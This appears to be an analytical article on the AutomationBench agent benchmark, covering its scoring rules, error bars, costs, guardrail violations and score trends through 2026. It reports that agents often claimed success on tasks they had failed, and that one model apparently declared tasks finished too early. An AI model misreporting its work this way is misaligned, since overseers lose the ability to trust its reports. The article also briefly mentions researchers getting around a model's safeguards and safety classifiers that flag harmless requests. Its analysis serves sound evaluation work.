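The hint sheets partly address this worry. If Haiku passes a task with hints, the necessary endpoints exist and the checks don't contradict one another. Testing with hints can also catch wrong answers in the grading code, because the hints leave out the values. Haiku has to work out for itself that €120,000 is $156,000, and it would fail if the code expected a different figure.

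But a task can be solvable with hints and still be unfair without them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats a task as faulty if an agent can't find everything it needs in the request, the files provided or ordinary knowledge of the field. A hint sheet can hide this fault by supplying the missing information.

The fire drill task may be an example. One check requires the Slack message to contain "Due: 2026-02-18", so an agent that writes "due February 18" fails. The printed request only asks the agent to tell the channel that the task has been created, and nothing in the printed data specifies that form for the due date. The full version may specify it. If it doesn't, an agent couldn't learn the format by reading carefully, but a hint such as "include the due date as Due: YYYY-MM-DD" would let even a small model pass.

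Even with help, a small model that scores 80–100% leaves up to a fifth of the tasks unsolved. Shepard and Salimans say that larger models should reach 100%, but that single-digit variance remains. Five percent of the 657 tasks would be about 33.

Audits of other benchmarks have found many flawed tasks, which is a reason to be cautious about Zapier's results. *Veritas* (2026) examined 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, which are graded by deterministic code as Zapier's are, and found that 27 of them accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a well-known coding test, found that 480 of the 731 original tasks needed repair or removal. Nobody has published a comparable audit of Zapier's private tasks.

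Liu and colleagues used a stricter procedure for their training tasks. They accepted a task only if an actual run passed every check and an agent that did nothing would fail. A model also reviewed whether the agent could reach the evidence it needed, which hint sheets don't show. About one draft in nine failed on its first submission, compared with about three in ten when the model writing the tasks had no library of ready-made parts.

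The best evidence that most of Zapier's tasks are fair is that models have since solved them without hints. By early December, the top scores on Zapier's leaderboard ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations, and the best models on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard completed 94% of objectives. The remaining tasks, a large minority, may be very hard or broken.

Impossible tasks would make little difference to the April results. If one task in ten were impossible, Opus's score would rise from 9.9% to 11% when counting only the possible tasks. But no later model could score above 90% on the full set, and the impossible tasks would distort comparisons more as models approached that limit.

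## How the same work gets different scores under two rules

Zapier and Artificial Analysis run models on the same 657 private tasks with the same assertions. Zapier's headline number is the strict pass rate, while Artificial Analysis uses its own measure, the Score. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a Score of 68.5% and a strict pass rate of 41.6%.

### The two rules

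Zapier gives a task a score of 1 if every scored assertion passes and 0 otherwise. The strict pass rate is the average of these scores over all tasks, so an agent that passes 17 of 18 assertions on every task gets 0%. Zapier also calculates the fraction of assertions passed, but only as a diagnostic for debugging and training models.

Artificial Analysis gives a task the share of its objectives that the agent completed, or 0 if the agent broke any guardrail. The Score is the average of these results:

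Score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ ÷ oᵢ) × gᵢ

- **N** is the number of tasks, which is 657.
- **Σ** means adding up the results for every task, from i = 1 to i = N.
- **cᵢ** is the number of objectives the agent completed in task i.
- **oᵢ** is the number of objectives in task i.
- **gᵢ** is 1 if the agent broke no guardrail in task i, and 0 if it broke one or more.

Every task has the same weight, so completing one of two objectives in a short task adds as much to the score as completing 10 of 20 in a long one. Artificial Analysis also gives 0 to any task that ends in an error.

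In the same notation, a task passes the strict rule when cᵢ = oᵢ and gᵢ = 1, and such a task also gets full marks in the Score. On any single run, the Score is therefore at least as high as the strict pass rate. The gap between them is the credit for tasks that the agent left unfinished without breaking a guardrail.

### A contract renewal and four agents

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent that a customer, Norbury Dental, has renewed its contract. This invented task has five objectives:

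- The customer's status in Salesforce is "Renewed".
- The contract's end date is a year later than before.
- The renewals spreadsheet has a new row for Norbury Dental.
- The account manager has an email with the new price.
- The Slack channel #renewals has a message naming the customer.

It also has six guardrails, all of them true at the start:

- There is no message in #general.
- There is no message in #support.
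- The record for Norbury Dental Supplies, a different customer, is unchanged.
- Norbury Dental's expired 2024 contract is unchanged.
- Nobody has emailed the price to the customer.
- Nobody has emailed the price to the previous account manager.

Four agents attempt the task. The careful agent does everything right. The forgetful agent never adds the spreadsheet row but otherwise makes no mistakes. The talkative agent meets all five objectives and then posts the news in #general. The idle agent changes nothing.

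| Agent | Objectives met | Guardrails kept | Strict result | Score | Plain share of assertions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 1 | 100% | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Forgetful | 4 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 80% | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Talkative | 5 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 0 | 0% | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Idle | 0 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0% | 6 of 11 (55%) |

If these rows were instead one agent's results on four tasks, its strict pass rate would be 25%, its Score 45% and its plain share 84%.

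The plain share is the worst of the three measures because it gives the idle agent more than half marks. The amount of unearned credit also varies from task to task. On the double-booked meeting, where seven of the eleven assertions hold at the start, an idle agent would get 64%. Guardrails that hold from the start must therefore earn no credit. In the Score, they can only take credit away. The idle agent has gᵢ = 1, but it scores zero because its share of objectives is zero.

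### How far Astra got on the tasks it didn't complete

Based on its two September results, GPT-6 Astra earned an estimated average of 46% on the tasks it failed under the strict rule. The 41.6% of tasks it completed contributed 41.6 points to its Score of 68.5%, and the other 58.4% of tasks contributed the remaining 26.9 points.

That average includes tasks on which Astra broke a guardrail and scored zero. An unfinished task always earns less than full marks, so the 26.9 points from unfinished tasks must come from more than 26.9% of all tasks. On those tasks, Astra did some of the work, broke no guardrail and missed at least one objective. Guardrails can therefore have reduced the score to zero on at most about 31% of tasks. The published figures don't allow a closer estimate for Astra, because a zero could also mean that it completed no objectives.

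### Do the two leaderboards agree on strict results?

Artificial Analysis publishes the strict pass rate as Tasks Completed, so readers can compare its runs with Zapier's. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported 32.1% and Zapier 31.4%. On 657 tasks, those rates correspond to 211 and 206 completed tasks.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has figures for two more comparisons, 41.4% for Astra and 26.9% for Claude Opus 5. The Astra figure is from Zapier, whose Wade Foster wrote in a post reprinted by eChai Ventures that the company had run the test and got that score at max effort. OpenAI doesn't say where its Claude figures come from, but its figure for Fable 5.1 matches Zapier's, so the one for Opus 5 is probably Zapier's too.

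| Model | Artificial Analysis | Zapier, or OpenAI's table | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.6% | 41.4% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.1% | 31.4% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.3% | 26.9% | 9 |

The differences for Astra and Fable are within the usual 1% variation between runs, and the difference for Opus is slightly larger. Artificial Analysis got the higher number all three times, which could be due to chance or a small difference in set-up. For example, Artificial Analysis retries a failed model call up to 30 times, and an operator that gave up sooner would record more errors.

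The Fable comparison is imperfect because Zapier and Artificial Analysis both let another model take over when Fable's safety classifier blocked a step. Zapier used Opus 5, which handled about 40% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that its tests for the launch of Fable 5.1 used Anthropic's default fallback, which can choose either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. If it kept that setting for AutomationBench-AA, the two scores come from slightly different combinations of models. In that case, the scores are close partly by luck, and Astra is a better check.

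The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol don't fit, with 28.8% in Foster's post and 18.1% in OpenAI's table. The gap is far too large to be due to chance. Foster may have made a mistake, or the two scores may come from different settings or versions of the test.

The agreement is good evidence that Artificial Analysis runs the test much as Zapier does, but not that the tasks are fair, since both companies use the same assertions. The Score hasn't been checked this way, because only Artificial Analysis publishes it for the private tasks.

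### Zapier's case for all or nothing

Shepard and Salimans give no partial credit because "businesses do not want partially completed workflows." If an agent marks Norbury Dental as renewed but never tells the account manager the new price, someone has to discover the omission before they can fix it. Finding it can take longer than writing the missing email would have. In the April tests, agents reported success in most of the runs they failed, so a manager couldn't rely on them to point out what was missing.

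The strict rule also avoids having to decide how much each part of a task should count. The Score weights every objective in a task equally, though some matter much more than others. In the double-booked meeting task, three of the four objectives are pieces of text in one Slack message. An agent that posted the message without renaming the meeting would get 75%, even though it had announced a change it hadn't made. If it renamed the meeting without posting the message, it would get only 25%, though most people would consider the renaming more useful.

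The strict rule also distorts scores, because each task has about 18 assertions and the agent must pass them all. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each assertion independently, it would complete only 40% of tasks (0.95^18). At 90% it would complete 15%, and at 98% it would complete 70%. In practice the effect is weaker, because one wrong decision often fails several assertions at once, which concentrates mistakes in fewer tasks. Still, an agent with a strict pass rate of 40% may be getting nearly everything right, and a small improvement in reliability can raise the headline number a lot.

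Which score is more useful depends on whether a person will review the work. The strict pass rate is better for a workflow that runs overnight with nobody watching. But if a colleague checks every record anyway, an agent that reliably does four fifths of each task saves time, even though it would score zero under the strict rule.

### What partial credit can distinguish

Partial credit is most helpful for comparing weaker models, which nearly all sit close to zero under the strict rule. The Accio Team, which developed a small model called Occamy-1.0, tested ten models on the 600 public tasks for *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026). It reported both the strict pass rate and an average partial credit that leaves out assertions an idle agent would pass. Eight of the ten were:

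| Model | Strict pass rate | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 59.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.0% | 70.0% |
| Occamy-1.0 | 27.6% | 69.1% |
| Ornith-1.5 | 18.5% | 58.0% |
| Nex-N2-mini | 5.7% | 27.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 2.2% | 14.7% |

These numbers aren't comparable with the Score because they come from the easier public tasks, and the Accio Team describes no rule that breaking a single guardrail loses all credit for a task.

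Agents-A1 and Nex-N2-mini both score very low on the strict measure, only 3.5 points apart. Partial credit shows that Nex-N2-mini does nearly twice as much of the work. Partial credit is useful to developers because a model can improve a lot before it starts finishing whole tasks. The Accio Team found that the strict rate alone hid most of the differences between successive versions of its model, though it still used that rate as its main score.

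The two rules can also rank models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro completes more tasks than GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 gets about ten points more partial credit. When DeepSeek fails a task, it tends to leave more of it undone, averaging 41% on failed tasks compared with 58% for GLM-5.2. On these results, a company that wants unattended automation should prefer DeepSeek, while one that plans to check the work might prefer GLM-5.2.

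Partial credit can hide differences too. DeepSeek and Ornith-1.5 are less than two points apart on partial credit, yet DeepSeek's task completion rate is 13.5 points higher. GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max tie on partial credit, and only the strict measure separates them. Partial credit does more to separate models at the bottom of this list than at the top, so it isn't always the finer measure.

### Is zero too harsh for one broken guardrail?

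Under Artificial Analysis's rule, the talkative agent gets 0% for one unnecessary post in #general. It would get the same score if it had also emailed the price to the wrong people, changed another customer's record and posted in every channel. The idle agent also gets 0%, though most managers would prefer the talkative one.

A milder rule could multiply the share of objectives met by the share of guardrails kept. The talkative agent would then get 5/5 × 5/6, or 83%, while the forgetful agent, which broke no guardrails, would get only 80%. Under this rule, an agent unsure which channel to use could raise its score by posting in both, even though guardrails are meant to prevent that kind of indiscriminate posting.

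Counting broken guardrails is also a poor way to measure damage. A single edit can break two of them, as renaming the wrong meeting did in the double-booked meeting task, and Zapier may have written six guardrails for one task and two for another. Duplicates don't affect the score under the zero rule. A better rule would weight each guardrail by seriousness, so that leaking a price lowers the score more than a stray Slack post does, but someone would have to set weights for thousands of assertions, and people would disagree about them.

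The zero rule is easier to defend as a way of discouraging guesses. Suppose an agent has met four of five objectives, and the fifth is to email the account manager, but it isn't sure which of two people that is. If it stops, its Score is 80%. If it emails the right person, it gets 100%, but if it emails the wrong one, it breaks a guardrail and gets 0%. Sending the email raises its expected Score only if it is more than 80% sure who the account manager is. Under the strict rule it should always guess, because stopping scores zero. Since an email can't be unsent, the Score's incentive is much closer to what a business would want.

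Once an agent has broken one guardrail, breaking four more doesn't lower its Score any further, and neither does leaving the remaining objectives undone. This matters little for ranking finished models, but it would be a problem if a lab used the Score as a reward in training, because the reward would not discourage further damage after the first violation.

### Objectives Completed and violations per task

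Artificial Analysis also publishes several measures that help explain a Score. One is Objectives Completed, the share of objectives an agent achieved, whether or not it broke guardrails. The talkative agent would get 100% on it. Comparing it with the Score gives an idea of how much the agent lost by breaking guardrails. On Artificial Analysis's live page, the leading model, Gemini 4 Neon at xhigh effort, has 94% for Objectives Completed and a Score of 79.3%. If the company averages both in the same way, Neon loses about 6 points to unmet objectives and about 15 to broken guardrails.

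Violations per task is the average number of guardrails an agent broke in each task. It is misleading on its own because an agent can keep it low by doing little. The models with the lowest figures on the live page are Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, all at 0.00. With rounding, that means each broke at most three guardrails across all 657 tasks. These are small, older models, and they probably broke so few because they seldom get as far as changing anything.

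The average also doesn't show how a model's violations are spread across tasks. A model that breaks one guardrail in half of the tasks averages 0.5 violations per task, and so does a model that breaks five guardrails in a tenth of them. The zero rule gives the first model zero on half of the tasks, but the second on only a tenth.

### Objectives per violation

Objectives per violation divides all the objectives a model completed by all the guardrails it broke, so it accounts for how much work the model did. Suppose one model completes 6,000 objectives and breaks 400 guardrails, while another completes 600 and breaks 100. The first has four times as many violations, but it completes 15 objectives per violation, compared with six for the second.

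This only partly corrects the bias towards inactive models. A model that completed only 40 objectives in the whole test and broke one guardrail would have a ratio of 40, far better than the busy model's, and with no violations the ratio can't be calculated. A better ratio also doesn't guarantee a higher Score. When the leaderboard launched in July, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best ratio, 15.0, but its Score was about six points below that of Claude Opus 4.8, whose ratio was 13.5.

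Artificial Analysis also breaks down Objectives Completed by department and by application. Each task belongs to one department but can count towards several applications, because its assertions may concern Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A model that uses Slack well can still score low on it because of mistakes in other applications. For example, if an agent reads an outdated price in a spreadsheet and posts it in the right Slack channel, the assertion about the Slack message fails.

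## The July 2026 results: who led, what it cost and which rules were broken

Artificial Analysis published its first AutomationBench-AA scores on July 6, 2026. The table lists the four highest-scoring models and the best open-weights model, which anyone can download and run.

| Model and reasoning effort | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | Anthropic | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | Anthropic | 48.5% |
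| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 42.1% |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | Z.ai | 27.8% |

The scoring changed between April, when every model was below 10%, and July, so the higher July scores do not mean that models improved fivefold in three months. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested both times, completed 9.6% of tasks in April under Zapier's all-or-nothing rule and scored about 38% in July, ten points above GLM-5.2. Most of Gemini's increase probably comes from the partial credit given in July.

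### Is 48.6% better than 48.5%?

With 657 tasks, a gap of 0.1 points equals about two thirds of one task. Artificial Analysis ran each task once, so a single lucky guess could have reversed the order.

The standard error gives a better idea of how much luck is involved. It is the typical distance between a score on a limited number of tasks and the score the same model would get on an endless supply of similar ones. For a test with yes-or-no results, it depends only on the score and the number of tasks:

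√(0.486 × 0.514 ÷ 657) = 0.0195, or about 2 points

A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a measured score should contain the true score about 95% of the time. For Fable, that range runs from 44.8% to 52.4%, and Opus's score is in the middle of it.

Two points is an upper limit on the error, because the Score gives partial credit. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the yes-or-no formula tends to overstate the error when marks are fractional. For a given average, results are most spread out when they are all 0 or 1, and partial credit moves some of them towards the middle.

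The limit also depends on the tasks being independent, which they may not be. Shepard and Salimans grouped similar customer workflows before they wrote the tasks, so some tasks may be so similar that a model that fails one will tend to fail the others. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for Zapier's tasks, but it would not change the tie between Fable and Opus.

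### Why reruns vary by less than 2 points

Zapier says that scores typically vary by no more than 1% between runs. That figure is for a model repeating the same tasks, so it is consistent with a standard error of 2 points.

A model that always completed the same 319 tasks and always failed the other 338 would score 48.6% on every rerun, but it could easily score 46% or 51% on a different set of 657 tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between reruns "prediction noise" and the variation between sets of questions "data noise". The standard error above includes both.

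Data noise matters to a company choosing a model for its own workflows, but not to someone who only wants to know which model does better on these 657 tasks. The company's workflows may also differ from Zapier's in ways that error bars don't measure.

Zapier's 1% figure is for variation in the strict pass rate between reruns, and Zapier first gave it when every model's pass rate was below 10%. Pass rates close to zero have less room to vary than those around 50%. Partial credit tends to steady the Score, but its variation between reruns could still be larger or smaller than 1%.

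### Comparing models that took the same test

All the models faced the same tasks, so the gap between two of them is more certain than their separate error bars suggest. If these 657 tasks happen to be unusually hard, both scores drop and the gap changes less. The standard error of the gap is

√(a² + b² − 2rab)

where a and b are the two models' standard errors, and r is the correlation between their scores from task to task. If r is 0, the models find different tasks hard and the shared test doesn't help. For two models with Scores like those of Opus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the formula gives:

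| Correlation (r) | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 0.2 | 2.5 points | 4.8 points |
| 0.5 | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is usually about the same as one model's own standard error, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between their results. The correlation may be lower on AutomationBench, which would make the error of a gap larger. In April, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved mostly different tasks, and their overlap implies a correlation of about 0.2.

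Opus 4.8's lead of 5.9 points over Gemini 3.5 Flash exceeds the required gap on every row. But a ranking involves many comparisons, and with enough of them some gaps will look real by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six open models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims that one model beats another need a correction for this, as well as a question-by-question comparison. The five models in the launch table make ten pairs, and a simple correction for ten comparisons raises the required gap to 5.4 points at a correlation of 0.5 and to 6.9 points at 0.2. Opus's lead falls between the two, so it is probably real but not certain.

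Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, half a point apart, are tied. GLM-5.2 is clearly behind the other four.

Running every task several times would help. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when two models answer the same questions, and averaging over repeats reduces prediction noise. Artificial Analysis runs many of its other tests three or five times. Price may be one reason it runs this one only once, since a single pass by Opus 4.8 cost nearly $1,000.

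### How Fable 5 came to hand over 18% of its tasks

Fable's result also includes some work by Opus 4.8. Anthropic launched Fable on June 9, 2026 with safety classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, but on AutomationBench-AA it happened in about 18% of tasks.

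Anthropic had changed the classifiers in the meantime. On June 12, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic trained a new classifier before access returned on July 1. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Before the change, Artificial Analysis (2026) had recorded fallbacks on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, another of its tests of office work.

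No source explains why a classifier would flag an update to a sales record. A plausible guess is that an agent searching API documentation and sending raw web requests looks more like a programmer, or an intruder, than an office worker.

Longer tasks also give a classifier more chances to flag a turn. If it flagged 1.4% of an agent's turns at random, a 14-turn task would have an 18% chance of at least one flag. So even a classifier that is rarely wrong about individual requests can interrupt a large share of tasks.

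According to *Refusals and fallback*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation, after a flag the same request goes to the second model, which answers in Fable's place. If the classifier stopped Fable partway through a response, the second model doesn't get Fable's unfinished reasoning. A setting can also send later requests in the same conversation straight to the second model for about an hour, because the classifier would probably flag them again. With this setting, a flag on the third turn could give Opus nearly the whole task instead of a single step. Artificial Analysis counts the tasks that involved a fallback but doesn't say how much of each one Opus did.

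### Do the fallbacks explain the tie?

Artificial Analysis suggests that the fallbacks likely explain why Fable did so little better than Opus. The arithmetic makes this doubtful.

Suppose Fable on its own would beat Opus by five points on every kind of task. If Opus did all the work on 18% of the tasks in Fable's run, and did as well on them as in its own run, Fable's lead would shrink by 18%, to about four points. For the lead to disappear, those tasks would have to score about 23 points lower than when Opus did them alone, which would be a large drop even though changing models midway could do some harm.

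The fallbacks could also have removed the lead if the flagged tasks were the ones on which Fable had the most to gain. Noise seems at least as likely as the explanation Artificial Analysis offers, since a lead of two or three points could easily disappear in a single run given the standard errors above.

Results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, also support the idea that fallbacks have only a small effect on averages. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did entirely by itself and 22.0% when the interrupted tasks were included. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% in its own run.

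How the evaluator treats a refusal can matter much more. Vals AI, another testing company, published Fable's results both with the fallback and with every refusal counted as a failure. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable ranked second with 93.18% when the fallback was used, but 94th with 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures on AutomationBench-AA would lower Fable's Score to about 40%, assuming the interrupted tasks had earned average marks. Fable would then have ranked fourth at launch, behind GPT-5.5.

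The 48.6% figure is a reasonable estimate of what a customer would have got from Fable 5 in early July with the fallback switched on. It is a poor measure of what Fable 5 can do alone, and it may become less accurate for customers because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

### Fable 5.1 and the missing part of the bill

The problem grew with the next version, Fable 5.1. In its run on Zapier's leaderboard, Opus 5 handled 260 of the 657 tasks, and Zapier counts those Opus 5 completed towards Fable 5.1's score of 31.4%. Zapier labels the entry "with Opus 5 Fallback" and leaves it out of the rankings by business area as "not directly comparable".

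It also warns that the stated cost per task covers only Fable 5.1, so the true cost is higher. Price comparisons should leave out that entry or treat its cost as a minimum. Some of the cost is easy to miss because Anthropic bills each attempt at the rate of the model that ran it, but the main token count in a response covers only the attempt that produced the answer, and the other attempts are in a separate list.

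Inspect, the evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model produced each response, according to the institute's *Fallbacks* documentation. With such a record, an evaluator can report the second model's share of the work next to the score and give separate results for the tasks that the first model did alone.

Zapier has since run Fable 5.2 with Anthropic's default fallbacks on every request. For Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, it reran only the tasks that the models had refused, this time with fallbacks, and kept the other results. This may be slightly more generous than changing models halfway through a task, because a rerun starts the task from the beginning.

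### What the models cost

At launch, the average cost per task ranged from less than five cents to nearly $1.50. Artificial Analysis gave these figures for three of the leaders:

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Tool calls per task | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 48.5% | nearly $1.50 | 35 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.6% | $0.49 | not given | not given |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 42.1% | $1.32 | 49 | 25 |

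Gemini 3.5 Flash was the bargain. It tied with GPT-5.5 at 37% of the cost.

Over 100 tasks, Opus would cost about $100 more than Gemini 3.5 Flash and earn 5.9 more tasks' worth of credit, or about $17 per extra task. An employee paid $40 an hour earns that in about 25 minutes. Opus is therefore worth the extra money if fixing an unfinished or botched task takes longer than that, but not for simple jobs that take a person five minutes.

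The cheapest models, at less than five cents per task, included DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus. Qwen3.7 Plus also broke the most guardrails of any model at launch. The published cost covers only tokens, not the time someone would spend fixing a model's mistakes.

### Few turns can mean efficiency or giving up

Opus 4.8 made about 2.5 tool calls per turn and GPT-5.5 about two. Making several calls at once saves turns, but the agent has to choose them all before it sees any of the results. This works well for reading a spreadsheet, an inbox and a calendar together, but badly when one call depends on the result of another.

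Opus 4.8 worked much like its predecessor had in April. GPT-5.5 differed more from GPT-5.4, taking about ten more turns to make only five more calls. It may have been checking results before going on, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took the fewest turns at high effort, with 13, only one fewer than Opus. It scored lower than models that took more turns, and Artificial Analysis thinks it was declaring tasks complete too early. That would fit what Shepard and Salimans saw in April, when agents often handled part of a list and reported that they had finished. But a low turn count and a low score are weak evidence for this, because an agent that confidently updates the wrong record will also finish quickly. Reading the runs would settle it by showing whether Grok left objectives untouched or changed the wrong things.

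### How often the models broke guardrails

Every model broke guardrails at launch. Artificial Analysis published rates for four of them:

| Model | Violations per task | Total over 657 tasks (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.46 | 300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 0.55 | 360 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 0.66 | 430 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1.26 | 830 |

Artificial Analysis sums this up as every model breaking business rules. An agent can break a guardrail by ignoring a rule it has read, or by mistakenly updating the wrong customer when two have similar names. The launch figures don't separate these cases. The difference matters to a business because better data could prevent many of the mix-ups, while an agent that disregards written policy needs closer supervision.

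An average per task doesn't show how many tasks had violations, but Fable's scores give rough limits. Fable completed 73% of objectives but scored only 48.6%, so it lost about 24 points to broken guardrails, assuming that Artificial Analysis averages both figures in the same way and that few tasks ended in errors. A task can lose at most its full mark, so Fable must have broken a guardrail in at least 24% of tasks. A task with a broken guardrail scores zero, so at least 48.6% of tasks must have had no violations. Fable, with some help from Opus, therefore broke guardrails in roughly a quarter to a half of the tasks.

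This is a high rate for software that acts without supervision. A company should expect a lower rate on ordinary work, because Zapier filled these tasks with decoys and because a company could block some of the mistakes with permissions.

Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 15.0 objectives per violation, compared with 13.5 for Opus. Multiplying each ratio by the model's violations per task gives about 6.9 objectives completed per task for Gemini and 7.4 for Opus. So Opus completed about 8% more objectives and broke about 20% more guardrails, yet its Score was 14% higher. The most likely explanation is that its violations were concentrated in fewer tasks, since a task can lose its credit only once.

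### Why Finance was the hardest area

Across all the models at launch, agents completed about a third of the objectives in Finance, compared with about 60% in Support and Operations.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of about 27 points. Each area has about 110 tasks, so one model's score in one area has a standard error of up to 5 points, and the difference between two areas has a standard error of up to 7. Averaging over many models doesn't make the gap much more certain, because they all faced the same Finance tasks, and if Zapier happened to write an unusually hard set, every model would score lower.

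Neither Artificial Analysis nor Zapier explains the gap, so what follows is conjecture. Finance tasks probably involve more calculation, and the grading code checks for exact figures. An agent that uses last month's exchange rate gets the wrong total, and if the total belongs in an invoice, a spreadsheet and an email, that one mistake makes it fail three objectives. A wrong decision in a support task, such as giving a ticket the wrong priority, might affect only one field. But arithmetic can't fully explain the gap, because Li and colleagues found failures involving calculations or dates in five of the six areas.

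The difficulty may also have come from how Zapier made the tasks. Shepard and Salimans hardened the ones that models found too easy, and they may have hardened some areas more than others. If so, the result reflects these particular tasks more than the difficulty of accounting. By December, Finance was no longer the lowest-scoring area on Zapier's leaderboard, so its tasks can't have been mostly impossible.

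The launch results give guardrail violations only for the test as a whole. Agents completed the most objectives in Support and Operations, but they may have broken just as many rules there as in Finance. A company deciding where to try an agent first would also need to know how many violations occurred in each area.

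## How scores rose between July and December 2026, and what the rise may mean

The highest Score on AutomationBench-AA rose from 48.6% in July to 79.3% in late November, and no model had beaten that by early December. The table shows the leader each time Artificial Analysis published results. The August figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), and the October figure is from the announcement of version 5 of its Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

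| Date of results | Leader | Score | Best open-weights model named | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 6 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 48.6% | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 27.8% |
| August 13 | Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 62.7% | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 53% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 68.5% | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 62.2% |
| October 27 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 78% | none | |
| Early December | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 79.3% | none | |

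Nearly all of the rise came in the 16 weeks to late October. Neon's lead over Argon is less than two points, which could easily be due to chance.

Scores for open-weights models rose even faster. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 had about two months earlier, and the gap between the best open model and the leader shrank from 21 points in July to six in September. By then, a company could run an agent on its own servers using a model with a higher Score than any model had at the July launch.

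### More work done, and more of it clean

An agent can raise its Score by completing more objectives or by breaking guardrails in fewer tasks, and the newer leaders did both. Fable 5 completed 73% of objectives in July. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon, share the best figure on Artificial Analysis's live page, 94%.

Dividing the Score by Objectives Completed gives a rough estimate of the share of completed objectives that came from tasks where the agent broke no guardrail.

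| | Claude Fable 5, July | Gemini 4 Neon, December | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives Completed | 73% | 94% | 1.29 |
| Clean share of that work (estimate) | 67% | 84% | 1.27 |
| Score | 48.6% | 79.3% | 1.63 |

By this estimate, the two kinds of improvement mattered about equally. Fable's Score would have been about 63% if it had completed 94% of objectives with its clean share unchanged, and about 62% if it had still completed 73% of them, but as cleanly as Neon did.

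The estimate assumes that Artificial Analysis averages Objectives Completed task by task, as it does the Score. If it pools all the objectives instead, long tasks count for more and the clean shares would differ somewhat. Fable's figures also include the work that Opus 4.8 did as its fallback.

On the same assumption, Neon broke a guardrail in 15% to 21% of tasks, compared with 24% to 51% for Fable. That is a big improvement, but an agent that breaks a guardrail in at least one task in seven still needs supervision on work like this.

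Neon loses far more points to broken guardrails than to unmet objectives, so most of the remaining gains have to come from breaking fewer guardrails. The three highest entries for Objectives Completed are all Gemini 4 models, and all score 94%. Some of the objectives they miss may be faulty, so that no agent can meet them, or the three models may fail in the same places because they are closely related.

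### Zapier's strict count and the price of a finished task

Gemini 4 Neon again has the best strict pass rate on Zapier's leaderboard, at 56.32%, or 370 of the 657 tasks. Google reports 56.3% and first place for the model, according to AiSeek's news summary *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026).

Argon almost certainly holds eighth and tenth place in Zapier's ranking, completing 51.29% of tasks at high effort and 50.08% at medium on the strict measure. The ranking uses list prices, but a note gives Argon's promotional prices as $0.85 per task at high effort and $0.77 at medium. The entries in eighth and tenth place are marked for promotional pricing, and their list prices of $1.70 and $1.54 are exactly twice those amounts.

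Neon finished 33 more tasks than Argon did at high effort, although its Score was less than two points higher. The number of finished tasks can rise more sharply than the Score when an agent starts finishing tasks that it used to nearly finish.

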